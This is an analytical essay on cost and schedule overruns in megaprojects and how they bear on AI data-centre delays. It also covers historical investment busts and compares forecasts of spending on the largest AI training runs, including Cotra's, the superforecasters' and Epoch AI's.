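Nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, according to the authors' summary for the Next Big Idea Club. Fewer than one in five of those also finished on time, so lateness is probably the more common failure. Flyvbjerg's earlier figures were far worse. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reported that nine in ten megaprojects had cost overruns, the same share as in the first sample of 258 transport projects. It also estimated that one megaproject in a thousand meets its targets for cost, time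 and benefits, by multiplying three one-in-ten chances as if they were independent. The later figure of 0.5% is five times as high.

The 0.5% is probably based on far fewer than 16,000 projects, because records of benefits are scarce. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a sample of 2,062 projects, of which 1,603 had data on costs but only 786 had data on benefits.

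Averages across all projects also hide large differences between types. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types, including these:

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
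| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

About 59% of IT projects finish on or under budget, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg). But the 18% that go more than half over budget exceed it by 447% on average. The average overrun across all IT projects is 73%, so the other 82% must have come in slightly under budget on average.

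The Olympics are the only type of project in which every case went over budget. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024) studied 23 Games and found overruns of 2% to 720%, with an average of 159%. They suggest that the fixed opening date is partly responsible. A host that runs into trouble can't postpone the Games or drop events, so it has to spend more. An AI developer that runs into trouble can delay a training run or make it smaller.

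Nuclear plants take 65% longer than planned on average. Flyvbjerg and Gardner point out that builders design most of them for one site and have few chances to learn from the previous plant. Crews building a solar farm install the same panel many thousands of times, so they get faster, and a fault in one panel doesn't delay the rest.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that this modularity explains much of the difference between project types. They classed solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as "modular natives" and found an average overrun of 12%, against 54% for all other projects. The gap was even wider for extreme overruns. Among projects that ran far over their estimates, each doubling of the ratio of actual to estimated cost made modular projects a sixth as common and other projects about half as common. With a tail as heavy as that of the non-modular group, the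 theoretical average is infinite. One new disaster can therefore shift the average of even a large sample, so the 54% figure is unstable.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of modularity. The researchers had no independent way to measure it, and the four project types they classed as modular were also the four with the lowest overruns. Pipelines, with a 14% overrun, make up 71% of the modular group, while roads, with 15%, are in the other group. IT projects account for just over half of that group, and without them its average overrun falls from 54% to 33%.

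### Four explanations

The most innocent explanation is optimism. People picture their own plan going well and give too little weight to how similar plans turned out. Experts do this too. In one experiment Flyvbjerg describes, finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The actual return fell outside the range 67% of the time, instead of the expected 20%.

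A second explanation is that people deliberately understate costs because projects with honest estimates lose the competition for funding. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Understating costs also distorts the choice between projects, since the one with the most misleading estimate looks best on paper.

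Optimism and deception are hard to tell apart because both lead to low cost estimates and high benefit forecasts. Flyvbjerg argued that innocent mistakes should become smaller as planners learn, but overruns had stayed high for 70 years. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo replied that even experts often fail to learn from mistakes. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes matter, and that deception matters more when the stakes and political pressure are high.

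People can also become more committed to a project as they spend more on it. Those who have paid a lot for tickets to a basketball game are more likely to drive to it through a snowstorm, though the money is gone either way. Some promoters exploit this tendency deliberately. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote of public projects that "the first budget is really just a down payment". The film director Elia Kazan described quickly signing actors and building sets so that the studio would lose too much by stopping the film.

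Flyvbjerg's last explanation is the appeal of size itself, which he divides into "four sublimes". Engineers enjoy building the first or largest of something (the technological sublime), and politicians like monuments to themselves and their causes (the political sublime). Businesses and unions value the money and jobs (the economic sublime), and designers and the public enjoy beautiful structures (the aesthetic sublime). These groups form a coalition that wants the project to go ahead.

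This explains why people want large projects better than it explains why their estimates are wrong. It is also hard to test, since almost any large project would please engineers and contractors. Three of the four apply easily to AI data centres, as they do to record skyscrapers. The exception is beauty, which few people would see in a data centre.

### The dispute over measurement

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) argue in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* that the choice between error and lie is a false one and ignores how owners buy large infrastructure. In a follow-up, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue that the data behind the optimism explanation reflect "methodological artifacts".

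The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Suppose planners first estimate that a railway will cost $100 million. The estimate is $130 million when the government approves the project and $150 million when a builder signs the contract, and the final cost is $165 million. The overrun is 65% from the first estimate, 27% from approval and 10% from the contract. If the government added two stations after the first estimate, part of the increase isn't an overrun in the usual sense.

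Flyvbjerg measures overruns against the cost estimate at approval to test whether the people who decided to build were well informed. That is sensible for studying decisions, but the contract price is a better baseline for judging a builder's performance.

Overruns can also appear when nobody is biased. Suppose many projects would each cost $100 million, and honest estimators are equally likely to say $70 million or $130 million. If owners approve only the projects with low estimates, everything they build will go 43% over budget. The estimates are right on average, but the owners pick the ones that are too low. Overruns alone therefore can't prove optimism or deception. The engineer's remark and others like it show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes.

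### Forecasting from past projects

Planners can use reference-class forecasting to correct an estimate without knowing why such estimates tend to be low. They find similar completed projects, look at how far each exceeded its estimate, and raise the new estimate until the risk of an overrun is acceptable. The method grew out of a 1979 proposal by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky.

Olympic hosts typically set aside 10% to 15% for overruns, but half of past Games went more than 118% over budget and a fifth went more than 273% over. A city with a $5 billion estimate would therefore need to budget $10.9 billion to have an even chance of not overspending, and $18.7 billion to reduce the chance of overspending to one in five.

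The method depends on choosing the right group of completed projects for comparison, and hardly any are comparable to the largest AI data centres. The method also gives planners more money to spend, which could make the higher forecast come true.

The economist Albert Hirschman would have objected that accurate forecasts can stop worthwhile projects. In a 1967 book, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties they will face and their own ability to solve them. Ignorance of the difficulties lets a project start, and people then find solutions they would never otherwise have looked for. He called this the Hiding Hand. One of his favourite examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in then East Pakistan, which lost much of its planned bamboo supply but found other sources.

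In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects from 104 countries, whereas Hirschman had studied 11 projects. His idea implies that benefits typically exceed their forecasts by more than costs do, but Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found that this was rare and the opposite was common. In Flyvbjerg's 2021 figures, for a sample with the same number of projects and project types, costs were 39% above estimates and benefits were 6% below. None of the eight project types delivered more benefits than forecast on average.

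Hirschman could still be right about some kinds of project. Judging by how many projects had cost data and how many had benefit data, only about 327 had both. The test also measured benefits in the first year of operation, when some solutions might not yet have produced theirs, though Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that projects with poor first years usually continue to disappoint. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, accepts that the Hiding Hand exists and disputes only that it is typical.

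Investors in AI may care more about the average return than the typical project's return. If four out of five projects return half their cost and the fifth returns ten times its cost, most projects lose money but the group returns 2.4 times the investment. Infrastructure data contain few such successes because a railway can't carry a hundred times the passengers its planners expected. An AI model's revenue could exceed its forecast by a much larger factor than a railway's ridership could. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's result is therefore good evidence about how often optimistic projects disappoint, but weaker evidence about whether optimistic investments in AI are profitable on average.

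### What carries over to data centres

Flyvbjerg and colleagues name data centres as a modular type of project, though they have no data on them. A data centre contains thousands of nearly identical racks, and a builder can repeat the same hall several times on one campus. A data centre can also start running before it is complete. The first chips at Colossus 2 were running while builders were still adding more, whereas a nuclear plant earns nothing until all of it is ready.

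The split of the costs also favours small overruns. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, and the buyer knows most of their prices when ordering. If the remaining 20% went over by 58%, the average for buildings, the total would rise by about 12%. A gigawatt site would then cost $42 billion instead of $38 billion. (This leaves out any rise in chip prices, which construction data can't predict.)

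Power could upset this calculation at the largest sites, especially those that build their own plants. Based on the table above, gas-fired plants should go over budget by much less than nuclear ones, and solar farms by almost nothing. Sites that run entirely off the grid are still rare, according to Latitude Media. Most of the others need a grid connection, which depends on a utility, scarce equipment and local consent. Even with all its racks installed, a site can't run without power, so modular construction does more to keep it on budget than on schedule.

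### Delays at AI data centres in 2025 and 2026

The energy research firm Sightline Climate tracked 110 data centres due to open in 2025. According to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, so most of the affected projects were delayed rather than cancelled. The article also reports more than ten new proposals in one month for US states to suspend data centre construction.

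Sightline expected 2026 to be worse. Developers planned to complete 140 projects with 16 gigawatts of capacity that year, but the firm predicted that 30% to 50% of the projects would be late, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). The usual causes were power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. TechSpot adds that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction. Since large sites take a year or more to build, much of the rest had little chance of opening in 2026.

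SemiAnalysis objects that Sightline's list favours large, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers who had not yet begun to build. On this view, careful analysts never expected that capacity in 2026, so its absence is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The disagreement is again about when to start measuring. A large share of data centres are late when measured from the announcement, but the share is probably much smaller when measured from the start of construction.

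In April 2026, the analytics firm SynMax used satellite images to estimate that about 40% of AI data centre sites would probably be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware. One was a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle was to equip for OpenAI by late 2026. Builders had cleared land for six of the ten buildings but made visible progress on only one. SynMax thought this building might be ready by the end of the year, though 2027 was more realistic. The companies involved denied that their projects were behind schedule.

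In December 2025, Oracle delayed the delivery of several OpenAI data centres from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. The Stargate partners, who build sites for OpenAI, also stopped planned projects in Britain and Norway and decided not to expand their main site in Abilene, Texas. Unlike the delays, these decisions may show that the partners were willing to cut their losses.

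By October 2026, at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, been withdrawn or failed to win approval that year, according to a Financial Times article summarised by 정 (2026) in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The newspaper found that AI companies in a hurry had relied on inexperienced builders without properly checking whether the projects were feasible or funded. This could cause delays even if the builders were honest, because a company that rents from whoever promises the earliest opening will often pick someone who is too optimistic, just as choosing the lowest estimate produces overruns.

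The same article mentions a $45 billion agreement between Anthropic and the British company Nscale, which Anthropic could end if Nscale fails to fund its West Virginia site or deliver it on time. Such clauses, and ordering most of the chips late, limit the kind of escalating commitment that kept Britain in the Concorde project.

The largest site matters most for the largest run, but none of these counts measures it. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and listed no larger site before October 2027. Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million by November 2026, so it seems to have grown faster than expected, though Epoch AI may also have revised its estimates.

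The largest run needs only one suitable site to open on time. If five sites each had a 40% chance of being late, independently of each other, the chance that all five would be late would be about 1%. The real chance is higher because delays are linked. For example, the same shortage of electrical transformers can affect every site. The sites would also belong to different companies, and a developer whose own site is late can't always rent a rival's.

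### What a six-month delay costs

If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a delay of t months makes the largest run at any given date smaller by a factor of

5^(t/12)

A six-month delay would make the run smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A developer that had planned a run of 1e28 FLOP for a certain date could do only about 4.5e27 by then. A three-month delay would make the run 1.5 times smaller, and a one-year delay five times smaller.

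The same formula lets us compare delays with overspending. While compute grows this fast, delay is usually the bigger danger. On a fixed budget, a 54% overrun leaves 1.54 times less compute, the same loss as a delay of a little over three months. The 12% overrun estimated above for a data centre equals a delay of less than one month. But a two-year project that ran late by the nuclear average of 65% would open almost 16 months late, and the run would be about eight times smaller.

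A constant six-month delay postpones every run but doesn't change the growth rate. Growth slows only if delays keep getting longer. If each year's planned work takes 14 months, for example, compute grows about fourfold a year instead of fivefold.

These numbers apply only if the late site was the binding constraint and the developer has nothing to replace it with. GPT-6's cluster was only about 15% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A developer in that position could make up for a 2.2-fold shortfall by moving chips from other work, if those chips are close enough together and it thinks the run is worth the disruption.

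### The railway mania and the telecom boom

Delays postpone compute, but a loss of investor confidence can end its funding. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, for example, Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line in a few years. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850.

Railway construction carried on after the crash because investors had paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments, which the companies demanded as work went on. Construction spending therefore peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. Companies abandoned many of the approved lines, but Britain's network still nearly tripled between 1844 and 1850, to about 6,000 miles. Many shareholders earned poor returns, but passengers and freight customers used the track for generations, often after larger companies had absorbed the original ones.

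The telecom boom of the late 1990s left behind even more spare capacity. Telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and in 2002 both Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. Global Crossing had spent over $10 billion on its network, and a Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million.

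Most of the new fibre was carrying no traffic at the time. Surviving carriers and later internet companies, including Google, bought or leased it cheaply and used it to carry broadband and online video. People did want the capacity, but later than the original investors had expected. The evidence of demand for AI is stronger, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. Demand could still grow less than lenders and shareholders expected when they put up the money.

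AI chips would lose much of their value during a long wait, unlike railway track and fibre. A railway cutting or a buried cable lasts for decades, and fibre became more useful with age because engineers could send far more data through it by replacing the equipment at its ends. Each new generation of chips, however, makes the old one less worth running. If hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, it keeps 37% after three years and less than 20% after five. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same money will buy about 50 times as much computing power in ten years.

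The longer-lived parts of a data centre (the building, power supply and grid connection) make up only about a fifth of the cost. After an AI bust, someone might buy them cheaply, as the Singaporean company bought Global Crossing's cables, but would still have to pay for new chips.

### If new spending stopped

Suppose that all spending on new AI hardware stopped tomorrow, no more chips arrived, and a tenth of the existing chips failed each year. The table shows how large one developer's biggest run could then be, relative to its size today. The middle column assumes that the developer gives the run 60% of its chips instead of 15%.

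| Years after the halt | Same share of chips | Four times the share | If growth had continued at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 125 |

The largest run would not have to shrink much in the first three years, and it could even grow about threefold. But after three years, even with four times the share of chips, it would be less than a fortieth of the size it would have been without the halt.

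A real halt would probably be more gradual. Some orders are impossible to cancel, and builders would finish sites that were nearly ready, as railway companies did after 1845. Chips could keep arriving for a year or more, so the largest training run might still grow in the first year and level off in the second. Large technology companies could also go on replacing worn-out chips from their own profits.

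A bust would also make existing chips cheaper to use. An H100-equivalent in OpenAI's fleet uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour if power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an owner with idle chips would rather rent them out for 50 cents an hour each than leave them off. At that price, renting Grok 4's compute would cost about $175 million instead of $700 million. A surviving developer could also buy a bankrupt rival's chips and combine them with its own.

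The cause of the halt would determine whether anyone used this opportunity. If customers had lost interest in AI, chips would be plentiful, but few companies would want to pay for a larger model. If customers still wanted AI but lenders had become wary, developers would need most of their chips to serve them and earn cash. A company that had relied on new investment to cover its losses might be unable to pay even for the chips it already rented. In both cases, the largest run could stop growing well before it reached the limits of the hardware.

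If investors returned after three years, growth could restart faster than it began. Buildings with power connections would already be in place, and companies could fill them with new chips within months instead of waiting about two years for a new site. Those chips would give about 3.3 times as much computing power per dollar as the ones bought just before the halt, if chipmakers had kept improving them despite losing their biggest customers.

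## How forecasts of training compute treat spending

Anyone who forecasts the largest training run several years ahead has to assume something about what developers will pay, and whether a bust will interrupt them. Most forecasts use some version of this equation:

largest run in t years = (today's spending × g^t) × (today's FLOP per dollar × h^t)

Forecasters have mostly assumed that compute per dollar grows by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.5 a year, but the yearly growth factors they assume for spending on the largest training runs range from less than 1.1 to more than 5. Because no budget can grow at such rates forever, many also cap spending, usually at a share of a country's GDP.

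### Extrapolating until nobody can pay

Carey's 2018 reply to OpenAI forecast when spending on the largest AI experiments would reach its limit. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Costs would reach the company limit within about 4.5 years and the government limit within six, by 2024 at the latest.

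Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in a paper also called *AI and Compute*. At Google's cloud prices, a run on the old trend would cost more than the Apollo program's yearly budget by October 2024 and more than the whole US GDP by June 2026. The trend grows so fast that doubling compute per dollar every two years would delay the GDP date by only 11 months. Errors in the benchmarks also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, over five times the Congressional Research Service's figure for the peak year, but correcting this makes the Apollo date only about eight months earlier.

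Both papers were right that the trend had to break, but it broke long before developers reached the limit of what they could afford. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling in the compute of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Getting back on trend would have taken a run 100 times the size of GPT-3. Since GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, that run would have cost around $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion. Google could have paid for it, but as far as anyone knows, nobody tried. A forecast based on what developers can afford therefore gives only the latest date at which a trend can end.

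Diminishing returns may explain why developers stop earlier. A follow-up brief from CSET estimated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working programs it wrote from about 65% to 75%. A $1 billion budget would bring the share to only about 80%, and $1 trillion to about 90%. The brief concluded that growth in the largest runs seemed to be slowing, but noted that users had already beaten those pass rates by finding better ways to use existing models. Developers have since spent well over $100 million on single runs, so they evidently expected the improvement to be worth the money, or expected better methods to increase it.

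The ceilings on spending have also risen. Amazon forecast $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, which covers much more than one experiment but is ten times what Carey thought a company could spend on one. The think tank CNAS (2024) thought private companies could pay, without government money, for about a million times GPT-4's effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better methods.

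### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a forecast of when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", which would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute the training would take, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Cotra then compared this estimate with the largest training run a developer could buy each year.

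Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would have to double about every six months until then, which seemed consistent with recent growth and with the budgets of companies such as Google. Cotra thought there was enough excitement about AI for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run even if it produced little more than promising research. Cotra also guessed that the largest secret runs were already two to eight times bigger than the largest published ones.

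For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it thought it could build a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each had over $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of their value for a single venture. A company might therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by 2040. Since the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, Cotra put the run at about $100 billion.

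Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion over 15 years doubles 6.6 times, or once every 2.3 years. Cotra called this "about two years", and different versions of the model use 2 or 2.5 years. The difference is small at first. By 2030 the run costs $5.7 billion with the faster doubling and $4 billion with the slower one.

Spending stops growing this fast once a run costs 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and then grows with GDP at 3% a year. It reaches that level around 2042 if it doubles every two years, and around 2047 if it doubles every 2.5 years. According to the report, as quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra based the 1% on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP in total, and on Apollo, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

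The ceiling applies only to the final run, so it is less cautious than it looks next to those totals. By Cotra's ratio of project cost to final-run cost, a project whose final run cost 1% of GDP would cost 2% to 10% of GDP in total. In 2024, OpenAI's largest run accounted for about 6% of its compute spending. At that ratio, a developer whose largest run cost 1% of GDP would spend about 17% of GDP on compute.

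Cotra also had doubts about the ceiling. In an online discussion of the report, Cotra said a share of world output had been another option, and that the report used GDP mainly because it offered more historical comparisons. Cotra thought a better method would estimate how much a transformative model would add to the world economy and how much of that its developer could keep, then use that expected profit to work out what a rational firm should invest. Another participant objected that some of the money might come from people who didn't need a return. Cotra agreed that spending could be irrational, but thought companies were more likely to spend too little than too much, because they might not be able to raise enough capital.

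Here is a simple version of that calculation. Suppose a company expects to gain V if its run produces a transformative model. It doesn't know how much compute that takes, so it gives an equal chance to each of k successive tenfold increases in cost. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds 1/k to its chance of success, and another dollar is worth spending up to

C = V / (k × ln 10)

If the prize V is $10 trillion and k is 12, the company should spend up to $360 billion on one run, a little over 1% of US GDP. The match with Cotra's ceiling is a coincidence, since a prize of $1 trillion would give a limit of $36 billion. The most investors should pay rises in proportion to the prize they expect, which a ceiling set at a fixed share of GDP leaves out.

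### What the superforecasters expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast various risks to humanity and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered, and their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million. Their answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

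At that rate, the largest run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. The upper end of the forecast, which uses the median of the forecasters' 95th percentiles, was $70 million for 2024 and implies about $1 billion for 2050.

Many of the forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One team wrote that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google and to a shortage of text, which they thought would keep models small. One forecaster suspected that researchers had been spending for status and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. Hadshar also reports that one team cited Carey's calculation as evidence that growth could not last. Forecasters who expected more spending considered what companies could pay, as Cotra had, or competition and the possibility of a government megaproject.

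Because of the same tech downturn, Cotra thought in a 2022 update that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was a little less likely than before.

Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that someone could afford the compute needed for transformative AI by 2050. With the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware prices and progress in methods, the chance fell to about 20%. The doubling time of spending contributed more to this drop than any other input.

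### Scoring the forecasts

To compare these forecasts with what happened, the table defines cost as the price of renting the chips for the final run, at about $2 per H100-hour for the recent models.

| Forecast | Predicted | Largest known run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, by the end of 2020 | At least $20 million | About $5 million (GPT-3) | 4 times too high |
| Cotra, by 2025 | $1 billion | About $700 million (Grok 4) | 1.4 times too high |
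| Superforecasters, by the end of 2024 | $35 million | Nearly $400 million (GPT-4.5) | 11 times too low |
| Superforecasters, upper end | $70 million | Nearly $400 million (GPT-4.5) | Almost 6 times too low |

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was much better. It was in 2020 dollars, and prices have since risen by about a quarter, so its true error is closer to a factor of 1.8. The superforecasters had two more years of information and were forecasting for a nearer date, yet GPT-4.5 exceeded what their answers imply for 2050.

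Part of their error came from secrecy. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI did the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament. Even its amortised cost was about $40 million. The largest run may therefore have passed the forecast for 2024 before the tournament ended. The question covered unreleased models, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their written arguments.

Whether a forecast looks right depends partly on how "cost" is defined. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the systems of 100,000 H100s used to train the largest models of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion to buy and install. If "cost" means this capital cost, Cotra's forecast was too low by a factor of four or more, and the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of more than 100. The superforecasters were further off under all of these definitions.

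Cotra's 2020 forecast also came very close on compute, partly by luck. It assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4 took 5e26. Cotra had overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. In 2022, Cotra raised the estimate of compute per dollar to 3.8e18 FLOP, at which $1 billion would have bought a training run over seven times as large as Grok 4's.

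Cotra's forecast of the doubling time after 2025 is harder to check because so little of the period has passed. A 90-day training run on GPT-6's cluster would cost about $1.1 billion at $2 per H100-equivalent hour. At that cost, spending would have grown since Grok 4 at a rate of one doubling every 1.9 years, almost what Cotra predicted. But OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run. At 60 days, the cost would barely have grown since Grok 4, and at 180 days, it would have tripled in 14 months.

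Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend was fairly accurate. Spending was the main reason Cotra's forecast differed from the superforecasters', but Cotra's largest error was in expecting methods to improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was closer to 200%. Cotra had said that this part of the model had received the least research.

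### Models in which spending responds to progress

Cotra fixed the path of spending in advance, but investors react to what AI can do. In 2023, Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, published a model that includes these reactions. In this model, once AI can automate a small but significant share of the economy's tasks, investors notice and increase their spending faster. AI also begins to help with the research that improves chips and methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, these changes moved the median date for AI that can do essentially all human work from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer estimates of growth in compute and methods into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

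Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) goes further by modelling the whole economy. One part converts investment into effective compute, allowing for obstacles to fast growth. A second calculates which tasks that compute can automate. A third calculates how automation changes total output, and how people divide that output between consumption and new investment. Investment depends on the returns people expect, so modellers don't have to assume a growth rate for spending.

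The circular link between compute and revenue makes these forecasts very sensitive. Suppose developers spend a fixed share of last year's revenue on compute, and revenue rises by a% whenever compute rises by 1%. (This is far simpler than *GATE*'s own equations.) If compute per dollar grows by a factor h each year, compute settles into growth of

h^(1/(1−a))

If h is 1.4 and a is 0.5, compute doubles every year. If a is 0.8 instead, it grows 5.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the long-run trend in training runs. As a approaches 1, the growth rate rises without limit. Nobody knows a well enough to tell these cases apart, and its value could change as AI takes on new kinds of work.

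Models like these explain why spending might accelerate better than a fixed path does. They are less suited to busts, in which investors change their minds faster than the technology changes. Some forecasters avoid this problem by treating investment as an input. Epoch AI's forecast of how many models will pass given compute thresholds uses median, aggressive and conservative scenarios for investment in the largest run.

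### How much depends on the growth of spending

Suppose the largest run of 2026 takes 1e27 FLOP and costs $1 billion to rent. If compute per dollar grows 1.4 times a year, it will be 3.84 times higher by 2030. Everything else depends on spending:

| Yearly growth in spending | Cost in 2030 | Size in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with the feasible 2e29 | Year the cost reaches 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
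| 3.5× (Epoch AI's estimate of the trend) | $150 billion | 6e29 | Three times too large | 2031 |
| 2.5× | $39 billion | 1.5e29 | Slightly below | 2033 |
| 2× | $16 billion | 6e28 | Below | 2035 |
| 1.41× (Cotra's two-year doubling) | $4 billion | 1.5e28 | Far below | 2045 |
| 1.09× (superforecasters) | $1.4 billion | 5e27 | Far below | After 2130 |
| None | $1 billion | 4e27 | Far below | Never |

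The last column assumes that 1% of US GDP is about $315 billion in 2026 and grows by 3% a year. The 2e29 figure is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest training run that chips and power would allow by 2030 if one developer could put about a quarter of the world's supply into it.

Spending growth accounts for almost all of the uncertainty about the size of the largest training run in 2030. If spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year rather than 2, that run is over nine times larger. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year rather than 1.35, the high and low estimates for recent chips, the run is only 1.5 times larger.

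Only the fastest path exceeds what Epoch AI thought feasible, but the 2.5× path would also require a developer to commit far more of the world's chips to one run than any has so far. If AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured in 2026, a run's share of the world's chips will rise if spending grows more than about 1.9-fold a year, because 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.6. For runs of the same length, that share would rise from GPT-6's 1.5% to about 2% by 2030 on the 2× path, 5% on the 2.5× path and 19% on the 3.5× path.

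The rental cost also makes the fast paths look cheaper than they are. Buying and installing 100,000 H100s costs about ten times as much as renting them for three months. At that ratio, the $150 billion run would need $1.5 trillion of hardware. If the 1% ceiling applies to this capital cost, the 3.5× path reaches it in 2029 instead of 2031, and the 2× path in 2032 instead of 2035.

The 2× path can be checked against *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which projects that if past growth continued, the leading system of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. By the same ratio, renting that system for three months would cost about $20 billion and provide around 8e28 FLOP, a little more than the 2× path gives.

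Other recent forecasts fall in the same part of the table. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from fivefold to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, mainly because runs would stop getting longer. They also expected a run of 1e29 FLOP by 2030, which would require growth of about 2.7-fold a year from Grok 4, within their predicted range. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year between GPT-4's system and the one OpenAI was building in Texas. Since price-performance improved 1.39-fold a year, spending on these systems must have grown about 2.6-fold a year. The paper expects growth to slow after 2028.

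### What slower spending would do to AI capabilities

Developers buy compute to get better models, so slower spending should also slow improvement. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate by how much. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

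In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute or from better methods, and developers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of methods)

growth of methods = (λ/β) × growth of compute for experiments

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and λ/β measures how readily extra experiments produce better methods. Growth means the rate of increase of the logarithm, so a quantity that grows by a constant factor every year has constant growth. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, the equations combine into

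growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon, because less compute for experiments also slows the improvement of methods.

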